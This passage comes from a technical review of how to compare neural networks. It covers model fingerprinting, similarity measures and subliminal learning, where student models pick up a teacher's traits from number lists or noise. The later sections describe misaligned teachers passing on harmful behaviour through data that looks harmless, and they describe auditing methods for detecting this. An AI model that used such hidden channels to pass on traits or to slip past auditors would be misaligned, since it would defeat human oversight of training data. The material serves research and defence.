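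REEF also gave scores above 0.92 to smaller models made by removing parts of Llama-2-7B, and exactly 1 after Zhang and colleagues reordered the neurons. Its results for merged models are less convincing, because the scores comparing FuseChat with its three source models (0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991) match those of three pruned Llama models in the same table to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

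With 200 inputs and 4,096 features, independent random numbers would score about 0.95. Unrelated models scored much lower, probably because a few directions dominate the hidden states of language models, which makes the effective number of features much smaller. Some bias probably remains, because the unrelated models' scores fell as Zhang and colleagues added examples and settled below 0.2. The gap between descendants and unrelated models also depended on the text. It was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but only 0.5 on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups.

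The unrelated models in these tests had different training data as well as different seeds, which made them easy to reject. In the SeedPrint experiments, small models that shared only their training data scored about 0.6 on REEF. REEF may be more reliable for large models, since even 700 billion tokens of fine-tuning is only about a third of Llama 2's pretraining data. But a score well above 0.2 could come from shared training data alone.

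Zhang and colleagues also tried to fine-tune a copy to escape detection. This ruined the model, and they conclude that thieves can't evade REEF this way. That conclusion calls for caution, because Davari and colleagues changed CKA drastically with little loss of accuracy, though in much smaller networks.

### TokenPrint: hidden states as lists of words

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) solve the numbering problem by translating hidden states into tokens. They give a model 250 unfinished statements, such as "The capital of France is", and take the hidden state near the end of the network. They then apply the model's output layer to it, skipping the remaining layers, and list the 20 highest-scoring tokens. Two models with different numbers of neurons can produce the same list.

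The similarity for each prompt is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two. If two lists of 20 tokens share 10, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. Some tokens are common in any context, so Wu and colleagues also measure the overlap between the models' lists for different prompts and subtract it. They call the result excess similarity.

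They tested 32 open-weight models with up to 32 billion weights and grouped the pairs by their documented relationship.

| Relationship between the two models | Overlap | Excess similarity | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same data without sharing weights | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Members of one family that differ in size | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
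| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| None on record | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

The highest average similarity was between models that share no weights. They come from the Pythia family, whose models differ in size but were trained on the same text in the same order. There were only three such pairs, and the result could be peculiar to Pythia, so Wu and colleagues also compared Pythia with models that other groups had trained on the same text. Excess similarity in the final outputs was 0.43 for RWKV, which isn't a transformer, and 0.35 for Cerebras-GPT, which has a different tokenizer, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models. After 0.7% of training, two Pythia models already had an excess similarity of 0.25, although the correct answer was among their top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts. Shared training text therefore seems a better explanation than shared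 knowledge of the facts.

TokenPrint distinguished pairs of models from the same family from other pairs with an AUC of 0.86. This score doesn't measure how well it detects shared weights, because many models in the same family were trained separately. The task also didn't require hidden states, since the final outputs gave an AUC of 0.90 and the five most likely tokens alone gave 0.87.

TokenPrint's robustness to fine-tuning depends on how much the training changed the model. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B had an overlap of 0.81 with its base, but a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had trained to reason like its R1 model had an overlap of only 0.31. When Wu and colleagues ranked 33 candidate bases for each of five such models, the correct one was always in the top two but came first only once. Quantisation to 8 bits left an overlap of 0.92 with the original. At 4 bits,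 the overlap was 0.82 to 0.85, barely above the 0.81 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, so TokenPrint might not distinguish heavy quantisation from light fine-tuning.

### From similarity scores to behaviour

If two models give different answers, their hidden states or final layers must differ. Models with different hidden states can still give the same answers, because later layers may ignore the difference. In the comparison of 64 vision models, many pairs had high accuracy on ImageNet but low CKA. Similarity was only weakly related to the gap in accuracy on ImageNet, but the relation was strong on datasets with a single subject, such as flowers.

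ReSi, a benchmark for similarity measures, tests this relation more systematically. According to *From Layers to Networks* (2026), it covers 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs, with ten seeds for each combination. For every pair of seeds, it compares the similarity score with differences in accuracy or in output probabilities. How well a measure performs depends heavily on the task, so one that does well on images may not do well on text.

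An investigator can test directly whether a difference in activations affects a model's output by copying activations from one run into another and measuring how much the output changes. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) applies this test to layers whose hidden states, as measured by CKA, changed in response to a system prompt. In 16 of 17 language models, replacing the activations of these layers changed the output more than replacing those of other layers. CKA had therefore located differences that affected behaviour, but only between runs of the same model. Copying activations between independently trained models is harder because their neurons have no common numbering.

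A high CKA score suggests that two models arrange these particular probes similarly along their dominant directions. It is evidence of shared lineage only if it exceeds the scores of separately trained models, preferably ones with the same training data. A low score shows that the arrangements differ, unless a few outliers caused it. If the score is high on ordinary text and low on noise, the models may differ only in how they handle inputs that users never send. In the example with features x₁ and x₁ + 3x₂, the score of 0.1 on noise shows that the second model responds to x₂. To find out whether this affects users, the investigator has to check whether x₂ varies in real inputs and whether later layers use it.

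## Whether synthetic inputs can show that two models learned different algorithms

Two models can learn the same algorithm, meaning the same sequence of steps from input to answer, even if their hidden states are so different that their CKA score is low. Models can also learn different algorithms that give the same answers. For example, one program might add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another gets the same total for every n by calculating n(n + 1)/2.

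A meaningless request can distinguish these programs. If n is 2.5, the first program adds 1 and 2, stops, and returns 3, while the second returns 4.375. But a third program might also add the numbers one at a time and return an error for 2.5 because it checks that n is a whole number. Its response would differ from the first program's even though both compute the sum in the same way.

### Two ways to add on a clock

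Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and identified two procedures that give the same sums.

Both procedures place the numbers around a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number that sets the spacing. The Clock procedure multiplies the coordinates of the two points to add their angles, using identities such as cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb. Each candidate answer c then gets the logit

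cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The Pizza procedure averages the two points instead. The direction of the midpoint from the centre gives the sum, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The logit is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both equal 1. The Clock procedure gives the correct answer a logit of 1 in both cases. The Pizza procedure gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre. For 4 + 10, the midpoint is at the centre, so every logit is zero. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, and the networks also combine several circles with different values of k, so both kinds of network reach 100% accuracy.

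The difference therefore shows up in the model's confidence. Zhong and colleagues measure it with a metric called distance irrelevance. They take the logit of the correct answer for every pair of numbers and calculate its standard deviation among pairs with the same difference a − b. They then average these standard deviations over all differences and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. In an ideal Pizza network the result is zero, because pairs with the same difference have the same logit. In a Clock network a − b explains little of the variation in the logit, so the result is closer to 1.

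A second measurement, gradient symmetricity, compares how the logits respond to small changes in the vectors for a and b. The same change to either vector has the same effect if the model averages them, but if it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other.

| Measurement | Pizza network | Clock network | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 | Logits |
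| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% | Weights |

An API that returned only the sum would not show any difference between the two networks, since both always give the correct answer. Log-probabilities should be enough to calculate a similar measure, because the probability of the correct sum depends on a − b in the same way.

Zhong and colleagues also checked that the formulas describe what the networks do. When they reduced the Pizza network's number vectors to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its logits, and the Clock formula explained 75%. The network's accuracy fell to 33% overall and to zero at certain values of a − b, as the Pizza formula implies. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b after the same treatment.

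The researchers used the 3,481 ordinary pairs of numbers as probes, so they didn't need meaningless inputs. They found the pattern by sorting the logits according to a − b. Only comparing the two networks' logits would show that they differ, but not why.

### Whether the two procedures are different algorithms

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that both kinds of network use the same algorithm. They downloaded one of the original Clock networks and one of the Pizza networks and examined groups of MLP neurons that share a value of k. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each group, and the inputs formed a disc. The Pizza procedure produces a disc because it adds two points on a circle, whereas the Clock procedure would produce only the rim. The researchers then trained hundreds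 more networks and found that neither of the earlier measurements always distinguished the two kinds, although gradient symmetricity still differed strongly on average.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds more abstractly, as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. The two kinds still differ at a lower level, according to the paper.

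The disagreement is partly about how finely to describe an algorithm, and there may be no single correct description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that, on average, 2.7 algorithms and 52 circuits fitted each tiny network in its basic experiment. But whatever one calls their procedures, the two original networks differ in how their confidence depends on a − b, and this difference showed where the damaged Pizza network would fail. It is easier to settle whether a difference predicts behaviour than whether it amounts to a different algorithm.

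### A hundred copies of BERT

An older experiment shows how much behaviour can vary among models that look equivalent on a standard test. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top.

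On the standard test, pairs of copies gave the same label to 93% of the examples on average. The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentences constructed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This works for many ordinary examples but fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

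| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Shared words, shortcut gives the right answer | 93% | 98% |
| Shared words, shortcut gives the wrong answer | 5% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% |
| – extra prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% |
| – passive sentence | 0% | 4% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the constructed sentences, so even the best copies often used the shortcut. Still, some had evidently learned to use word order much more than others. A later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), reports that the weights of the more successful copies and the failing ones lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training error with higher error between them.

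The probes worked because the researchers already suspected a particular shortcut and wrote sentences for which it gives the wrong answer. Random words would almost never produce such sentences. If the words in both sentences were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 30,000, the chance that a ten-word sentence contained all the words of a five-word one would be about 4 in 10¹⁸.

### Images optimised to make two models disagree

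An investigator who doesn't have a hypothesis can let an algorithm search for informative inputs. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, start with an image of random pixels and use the gradient to change it until two classifiers confidently disagree. To make model A see a 7 and model B see a 3, they maximise

min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)},

where p_A(7) is the probability that A assigns to the presence of a 7. Suppose A gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, while B gives 0.1 for a 7 and 0.8 for a 3. The four terms are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, so the score is 0.8. The researchers accepted images that scored at least 0.75.

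The experiments tested which models classify images most like people do. They used controversial images, which two models classify differently. A person can't agree with both models, so each answer counts against at least one of them. Thirty people rated 720 controversial images made from nine models of handwritten digits, along with 100 ordinary digits. Another 60 people rated images made from seven models trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

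When both models were standard classifiers, the images usually meant nothing to people, although each model confidently detected a different digit or object in them. Models that had also learned what images of each category look like matched people's ratings best overall, but no model matched them as well as people matched each other's.

The ranking changed on ordinary images. The best model of digits overall predicted people's answers to ordinary digits worse than the standard classifiers did. On ordinary photographs, the best model was a standard classifier, VGG-16. Similarity to people on synthetic images was therefore a poor predictor of similarity on real ones.

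Controversial images are also weak evidence of different algorithms. The search is designed to find disagreement, so finding some shows only that the two models are not identical everywhere. Golan and colleagues used one trained copy of each model. An investigator can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models' designs rather than chance without running the same search on copies that differ only in their random seed.

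### Inputs that one network treats as equal

Metamers are physically different inputs that a system treats as the same. The term comes from research on human perception, including colour vision, where different mixtures of light can look identical. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made metamers for neural networks to find out which differences the networks ignore.

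To make a metamer, the researchers recorded a network's activations at one layer for a natural image, then adjusted random pixels until they produced nearly the same activations. Every later layer then matches too, including the final answer. The researchers kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than two random images' activations match each other, and if the network gave the metamer and the original the same label.

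Groups of about 20 people sorted metamers made from ten image classifiers into 16 categories. They could recognise metamers made from early layers, but their accuracy fell almost to chance for the last layers, where many of the images looked like noise. The results were similar for two speech recognition networks and for image networks trained without labels.

Other networks, like people, generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across all the networks, the metamers that people could recognise were mostly ones that other networks could recognise too. Much of what a standard network ignores is therefore specific to that network. Training a network on adversarial examples made its metamers more recognisable to both people and other networks, while training on random changes of the same size did not make them more recognisable to people.

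Such peculiarities would make metamers good fingerprints, but they predicted little about the networks' behaviour on other images. Feather and colleagues compared how recognisable each network's metamers were with its accuracy on two benchmarks of unfamiliar images, such as line drawings and silhouettes. The correlations across 26 networks were −0.16 and −0.17, neither distinguishable from zero. A sample of 26 could miss a modest relationship but would probably have revealed a strong one.

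### When a different response to noise matters

Two models can have different metamers even if they learned the same algorithm. For the linear model with weights (1, 2, 0.7), the input (3, 0.3, 2) is a metamer of (3, 1, 0), because both give 5. The model with weights (1, 2, −0.5) returns 2.6 for the first input and 5 for the second, although the two models differ only in the third weight, an arbitrary value left over from initialisation.

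If two models disagree on noise no more than models that differ only in their seed, the disagreement is no reason to suspect different algorithms. A larger disagreement is more suggestive, but it could still have a harmless cause, such as a different architecture. Investigators would have stronger evidence if they could use the responses to noise to correctly predict how each model answers new, meaningful inputs. Arbitrary differences that never affect the models' behavior in use would not make such predictions possible.

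Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, are an exception because noise is their normal input, so if two of them respond differently to it, users get different pictures. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, discuss the finding that diffusion models trained on different datasets can turn the same noise into very similar images. This suggests that the models learned much the same things about images in general, though the similarity also depends on the further noise added during generation.

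### Predicting which rule a model learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, ran a prediction test of this kind, though with ordinary inputs instead of noise. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string either was properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore succeed by counting the brackets or by checking that they nest. The two rules disagree about strings such as ")(", which the researchers held back for the final test.

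All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings but differed widely on the new ones. To predict which rule each model would follow, the researchers examined its attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that set how much weight each position gets. They looked for a head that distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from all other positions, on at least 80% of the relevant ordinary strings.

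Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings, as the nesting rule requires. Checking for the head found 68% of the models that rejected most of these strings. In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn English statements into questions. Of the models that showed a similar sign, 76% used grammatical structure, and the sign appeared in 85% of all the models that used it.

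The heads didn't always carry out the rule they predicted. When Li and colleagues made all the heads spread their attention evenly, models with one common type of head became better at rejecting badly nested strings, so those heads had been hurting performance. A measurement can therefore predict a model's behaviour even when what it measures isn't part of the mechanism. By the same reasoning, a response to noise might reveal something about an algorithm even if the weights that produce the response play no part in ordinary use.

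Eighteen one-layer models in the experiment judged the new strings almost entirely by whether the first bracket was an opening one, a shortcut that would have failed on ordinary strings. It appeared only in models trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. Ordinary tests would not have detected it, but it was not harmless, because it determined how the models handled new strings that had a correct answer.

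Random strings of brackets would show whether a model counts brackets or checks their nesting, without access to its attention heads. About 16% of random strings of length 20 have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are badly nested, so a counting model would accept them and a nesting model would reject them. A model's response to a sequence of random vectors could identify its rule only indirectly, because neither rule gives a definite answer for such a sequence, as both do for a string of brackets.

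Li and colleagues have published their models, so noise could be tested directly. An investigator could feed random vectors to all 270 models, train a classifier to predict the learned rule from the logits of some of them, and test it on the rest. The classifier would have to do better than one given only each model's depth and weight decay, because responses to noise could easily reveal the number of layers, and none of the one-layer models learned the nesting rule. Li and colleagues did a similar check for attention heads, which improved the predictions even after they took the training settings into account.

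## What a student model learns from a teacher's responses to noise

A model can pass a trait to another model through outputs that look random. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a student model only on lists of numbers written by a teacher model with a preference for owls, and the student developed the same preference. They use the term subliminal learning for cases where a student acquires a trait from data with no meaningful connection to that trait. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026.

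### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

The researchers start with a model such as GPT-4.1 and give one copy, the teacher, a system prompt telling it to love owls. The teacher then continues lists of numbers, and the researchers discard every answer that breaks a strict format, leaving only answers like "285, 574, 384". According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), this filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data. Without using the system prompt, the researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining answers and ask it about its favourite animal.

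Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Numbers from a misaligned teacher also made students produce harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Code and written-out mathematical reasoning also transmitted traits.

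The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different origins. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, and Cloud and colleagues think the likely reason is that OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. If the numbers contained a reference to owls that any model could learn, the Qwen student should have learned it too. The researchers conclude that the numbers contain patterns specific to the model that generated them.

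### Recognising digits after training on noise

Asking for numbers is a meaningful request for an arbitrary answer. Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect with truly meaningless inputs, using a small classifier of handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this experiment with 100 random seeds:

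1. They create a network with two hidden layers and 13 output logits. Ten logits stand for the digits, and three auxiliary logits stand for nothing. The teacher and student are identical copies with the same random weights.
2. They train the teacher on 50,000 images of digits, using only the ten digit logits. The auxiliary logits have no target, but they change anyway because they depend on the same hidden layers.
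3. They train the student on 60,000 images of random pixels to reproduce the teacher's three auxiliary logits. The student sees no digits, labels or digit logits.
4. They show the student real digits and read its ten digit logits.

The students classified 55% of the digits correctly on average (range 26% to 76%), compared with about 10% for guessing. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), which reports the same effect in classical and quantum networks, describes the auxiliary outputs on noise as "a rich fingerprint of the teacher state".

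Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, tested which parts of the procedure matter, using a network with one hidden layer.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same initial weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Same initial weights, only the hidden layer trained | 73.1% |
| Same initial weights, only the auxiliary output weights trained | 8.4% |
| Different initial weights | 9.5% |
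| No training | 8.4% |

The student therefore learns about digits through the hidden layer, and only if it starts from the teacher's initialisation.

### Why the shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues prove that one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. The reasoning is short. Suppose that both models start from the same weights and that training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs that the student imitates, with respect to the weights, for some input. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this change with the teacher's is

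Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. The student moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the input is. If Δ was itself a gradient step that reduced the teacher's errors on digits, the student's step also tends to reduce errors on digits.

In a network with a single hidden unit, a student that starts with the same weights as its teacher can move towards the teacher's digit output by training only on the teacher's auxiliary output for noise. For an input x, the unit's value is wx, the digit output is 2wx and the auxiliary output is 3wx. Both models start with w = 1, and training raises the teacher's w to 1.4. On the noise input 0.5, the teacher's auxiliary output is 2.1 and the student's is 1.5. With a step size of 0.1, the student's w rises by 0.1 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.09, where 0.6 is the gap between the two outputs and 1.5 is the rate at which the auxiliary output changes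 with w. The student's digit output for x = 1 rises from 2 to 2.18, closer to the teacher's 2.8.

Now suppose the student's random start made its auxiliary output −3wx instead. The student has to raise that output from −1.5 to 2.1, which lowers w by 0.1 × 3.6 × 1.5 = 0.54. Its digit output falls to 0.92, so imitating the teacher on noise has made the student less like the teacher on digits.

The proof covers one small step from the shared start, but real training takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora checked whether the student's later steps still pointed in a direction that improves digit recognition. On average, 78% of them did, though the mean cosine similarity was only 0.0075. When the researchers removed the component in that direction from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, which shows that this component caused the learning.

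The altered students still learned to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs about as well as before. An investigator who compared only those outputs would therefore find that a student that can't read digits matches the teacher about equally well as one that can.

### Why noise works better than digits

Li and colleagues extend the argument to show how a lesson about one input reaches another. Let g(x) be the activations of the last hidden layer. The digit logits are W_z g(x) and the auxiliary logits are W_h g(x), where W_z and W_h are separate weight matrices. Let J_g(x) now be the matrix of derivatives of g(x) with respect to the earlier weights. The kernel

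K(x, x′) = J_g(x) J_g(x′)ᵀ

measures how much a training step on x′ changes the hidden activations for x.

Suppose the teacher takes one step on a digit image x_o, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of its loss with respect to the digit logits. The effect passes through the noise image x_u as follows:

1. The teacher's weights change by −η_T J_g(x_o)ᵀ W_zᵀ ∇ℓ, where η_T is its step size.
2. Its auxiliary logits on the noise image change by −η_T W_h K(x_u, x_o) W_zᵀ ∇ℓ.
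3. The student takes a step to reproduce this change, which multiplies it by η J_g(x_u)ᵀ W_hᵀ to give the change in the student's weights.
4. The student's digit logits on x_o change by W_z J_g(x_o) times that amount.

Combining the steps gives

Δz = −η η_T M Mᵀ ∇ℓ, with M = W_z K(x_o, x_u) W_hᵀ.

The direction −∇ℓ points towards the correct digit, and multiplying a vector by M Mᵀ never turns it by more than 90 degrees. The student's logits therefore either move towards the correct answer or don't move. With different starting weights, the two factors are no longer transposes of each other, so this is no longer guaranteed.

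This derivation treats the teacher's outputs as linear in the weights and assumes that each model takes one training step on one image. For longer training, Li and colleagues assume that the derivatives change slowly and that interference from other images averages out. Their measurements fit these assumptions but don't prove them.

The formula also implies that having few auxiliary logits limits how much the student can learn from the teacher. In the experiments, accuracy rose sharply as the researchers added logits, then levelled off once there were between five and ten.

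If K is close to zero, nothing passes from the teacher to the student. Li and colleagues argue that noise prevents this because it varies in every direction and so engages the whole hidden layer, whereas structured images engage only part of it. The student did learn more from random pixels than from real digits, and it learned least from constant images. This explanation is less secure than the derivation, because the formula doesn't show why a digit should overlap less with other digits than noise does.

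The order was similar in Qwen2.5-7B with a teacher that preferred cats. Students named cats 90.8% of the time after training on number sequences, 63.1% after gibberish prompts and 34.3% after medical questions, against a baseline of about 3%. But gibberish is less structured than a request to continue a list of numbers, so randomness alone can't explain the order.

### Three explanations for language models

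Several groups have tried to explain how number sequences change a language model's preferences, but in 2026 they disagreed about what the student learns and when the effect occurs.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) attribute subliminal learning mainly to a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. They measured how the system prompt "You love cats" shifts the teacher's hidden states on average, and how training shifts the student's. The two shifts became more similar as training went on, while a student of an unbiased teacher showed almost no such similarity.

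Adding the student's vector to the original model made it favour the animal, and undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of its preference. When the teacher wrote the numbers with its vector removed, students learned almost nothing about the animal.

On this account, the vector makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes its choice of numbers. The student learns the vector that reproduces this change, and so also learns to like cats. In another model, the same numbers correspond to a different vector or to none. The account also predicts which traits transfer. Among 16 animals, students usually learned to like those for which steering worked well, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Steering and subliminal learning both failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs.

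Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, asked whether the link between animals and numbers is meaningful or an accident of the model's weights. A meaningful link might lead a cat-loving model to write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student, which should weaken meaningful links but create more accidental ones. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B, which favours the accidental explanation. However, they tried only one version of this test and acknowledge that it doesn't prove that accidental links cause the effect in unaltered models.

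The two accounts agree that the link can be meaningless but disagree about what the student learns. Hadley and Gultepe found a steering vector in students only if they had used one to create the teacher. Students of prompted teachers preferred the same animal as their teachers, but their hidden states hardly moved in the expected direction. The choice of vector may explain part of the disagreement. Blank and colleagues looked for the shift that the system prompt produces, whereas Hadley and Gultepe looked for a vector computed from requests like "Tell me about cats". That difference doesn't explain why a steering vector that Hadley and Gultepe trained directly on a prompted teacher's numbers failed to transmit the preference. However, they inserted it after only one layer and used different models from Blank and colleagues.

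The third explanation concerns the training method. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrix and learns a small correction BA to it. The number of columns in B, called the rank, limits how complex the correction can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer rises and then falls as the rank increases. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

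They also found that the preference depends heavily on the system prompt. In one test, they trained a student to imitate a teacher that preferred wolves, while the student's system prompt said that it was ChatGPT. The student named wolves 98% of the time under that prompt but less than 1% of the time under Qwen's usual one. In a student trained with Qwen's usual prompt, applying the correction only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. Training had evidently attached the preference to words that appeared in every example.

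Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer when they trained all the weights, but they interpret LoRA as part of the mechanism because it makes a steering vector easier to learn. The word "artifact" looks too strong. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 examples per dataset and compared the ranks at one learning rate. When later experiments on Qwen used a separately tuned learning rate for each rank and up to a million examples, the trait transferred at every rank and when all the weights were trained. The digit classifiers don't use LoRA. The dependence on the system prompt is a more lasting result, because an auditor who tests a student under the wrong prompt could miss a trait it has acquired.

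### Why it takes thousands of sequences

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, created teachers with a known steering vector and measured how accurately a student could recover it. One student learned from the tokens that the teacher had sampled. Another read the same sequences but learned from the teacher's full probabilities at each position. It recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences, while the student trained on sampled tokens fell well short even with tens of thousands. The trait was therefore identifiable from a small dataset, and most of the additional data helped by averaging out the randomness of sampling.

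Their explanation resembles the linear case, in which training learns slowly along directions where the data vary little. Some components of the steering vector strongly affect the choice of numbers and others hardly affect it. If λ measures the strength of this effect, then after k steps the student has recovered a share

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

of a component. With ηλ = 0.1, it recovers 88% in 20 steps. With ηλ = 0.001, that takes about 2,100 steps. Meanwhile the student also fits the sampling noise. With N tokens, the variance of the resulting error approaches 1/(Nλ), so it is 100 times as large for the second component as for the first.

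Training for longer on a small dataset eventually makes the estimate worse. With 500 sequences, the error was lowest after 100 steps and then rose. With 8,000 sequences, it kept falling until step 880. New answers to the same 500 prompts helped as much as answers to new prompts. Chen and colleagues note that the analysis assumes small changes and a single vector, so it may not apply to prompted teachers or students trained with LoRA.

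For an auditor, the result makes log-probabilities much more valuable than text, if the API returns enough of them.

### Reading the trait from the numbers

FLIPS could often identify a model's system prompt from its random bits, but it had been given labelled examples of each prompt. Subliminal learning shows that such answers can also contain information about the prompt's content. Training a student to extract this information is expensive, and it doesn't name the trait. An auditor who asked the student only about politics, and not about animals, would miss its preference for owls.

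Simple attempts to read the trait directly from the numbers have failed. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to classify the data and also gave them many examples in the prompt, but neither method reliably detected the trait. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), a simple classifier separated a biased teacher's sequences from an unbiased one's with an AUC of 0.53, barely above chance. Hadley and Gultepe ran the numbers through the original model and found no sign of the animal in its hidden states. The gradients did correlate with the right steering vector, clearly in Gemma and less so in Llama, but this worked only for steered teachers and required an existing list of vectors to compare.

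Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, were much more successful. Their method searches for the system prompt that makes the numbers most probable under the original model. If s* is the teacher's prompt and s is a candidate, the average loss is

H(p(·|s*)) + KL(p(·|s*) ‖ p(·|s)).

The first term is the unavoidable randomness of the teacher's answers and doesn't depend on s. The second is the distance between the two prompts' output distributions, which is zero only if the distributions are the same. So with unlimited data, no prompt can do better than the true one.

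There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so a method called SALVE first replaces the prompt with 128 adjustable vectors. It uses gradients to fit these vectors to the numbers while keeping the model's weights frozen. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into sentences. It generates many candidates for each sentence and keeps those that make the numbers most probable.

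In tests with four animals and 10,000 number sequences for each, SALVE produced a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. One prompt began by describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats". An earlier method that also asks the model to put the vectors into words succeeded 17 times. Seven other search methods never named the animal, although one found gibberish prompts that fitted the numbers nearly as well as SALVE's.

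SALVE also recovered the animal from datasets that barely changed the student's preferences. For example, Llama 3 students learned almost nothing from numbers written by a Llama 3 teacher, even though the numbers contained information about the animal. When Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt during training and testing, these students began to acquire the trait. A student's failure to acquire a trait therefore doesn't show that the teacher's outputs contain no information about it.

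In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for an unknown trait in the students' weights instead. One teacher produces datasets for several tasks, and the researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the original model on each. They expect the trait to change every copy in much the same way, while the skills needed for each task vary. Their method, STIFLE, averages the weight changes and divides each direction's average by its variance across the copies. If the trait's average is 1 with a variance of 0.01, and a skill's is 5 with a variance of 4, the plain average points mostly towards the skill, but the division gives 100 for the trait and 1.25 for the skill.

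The researchers then amplify this direction in the model and see what it talks about. In their tests, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. STIFLE always returns a direction, even if there is no hidden trait. It fails if the trait varies between datasets or helps with the tasks, and it requires training several students. Researchers have also recovered a cat preference from a single student by comparing its activations before and after training, which still requires training that student.

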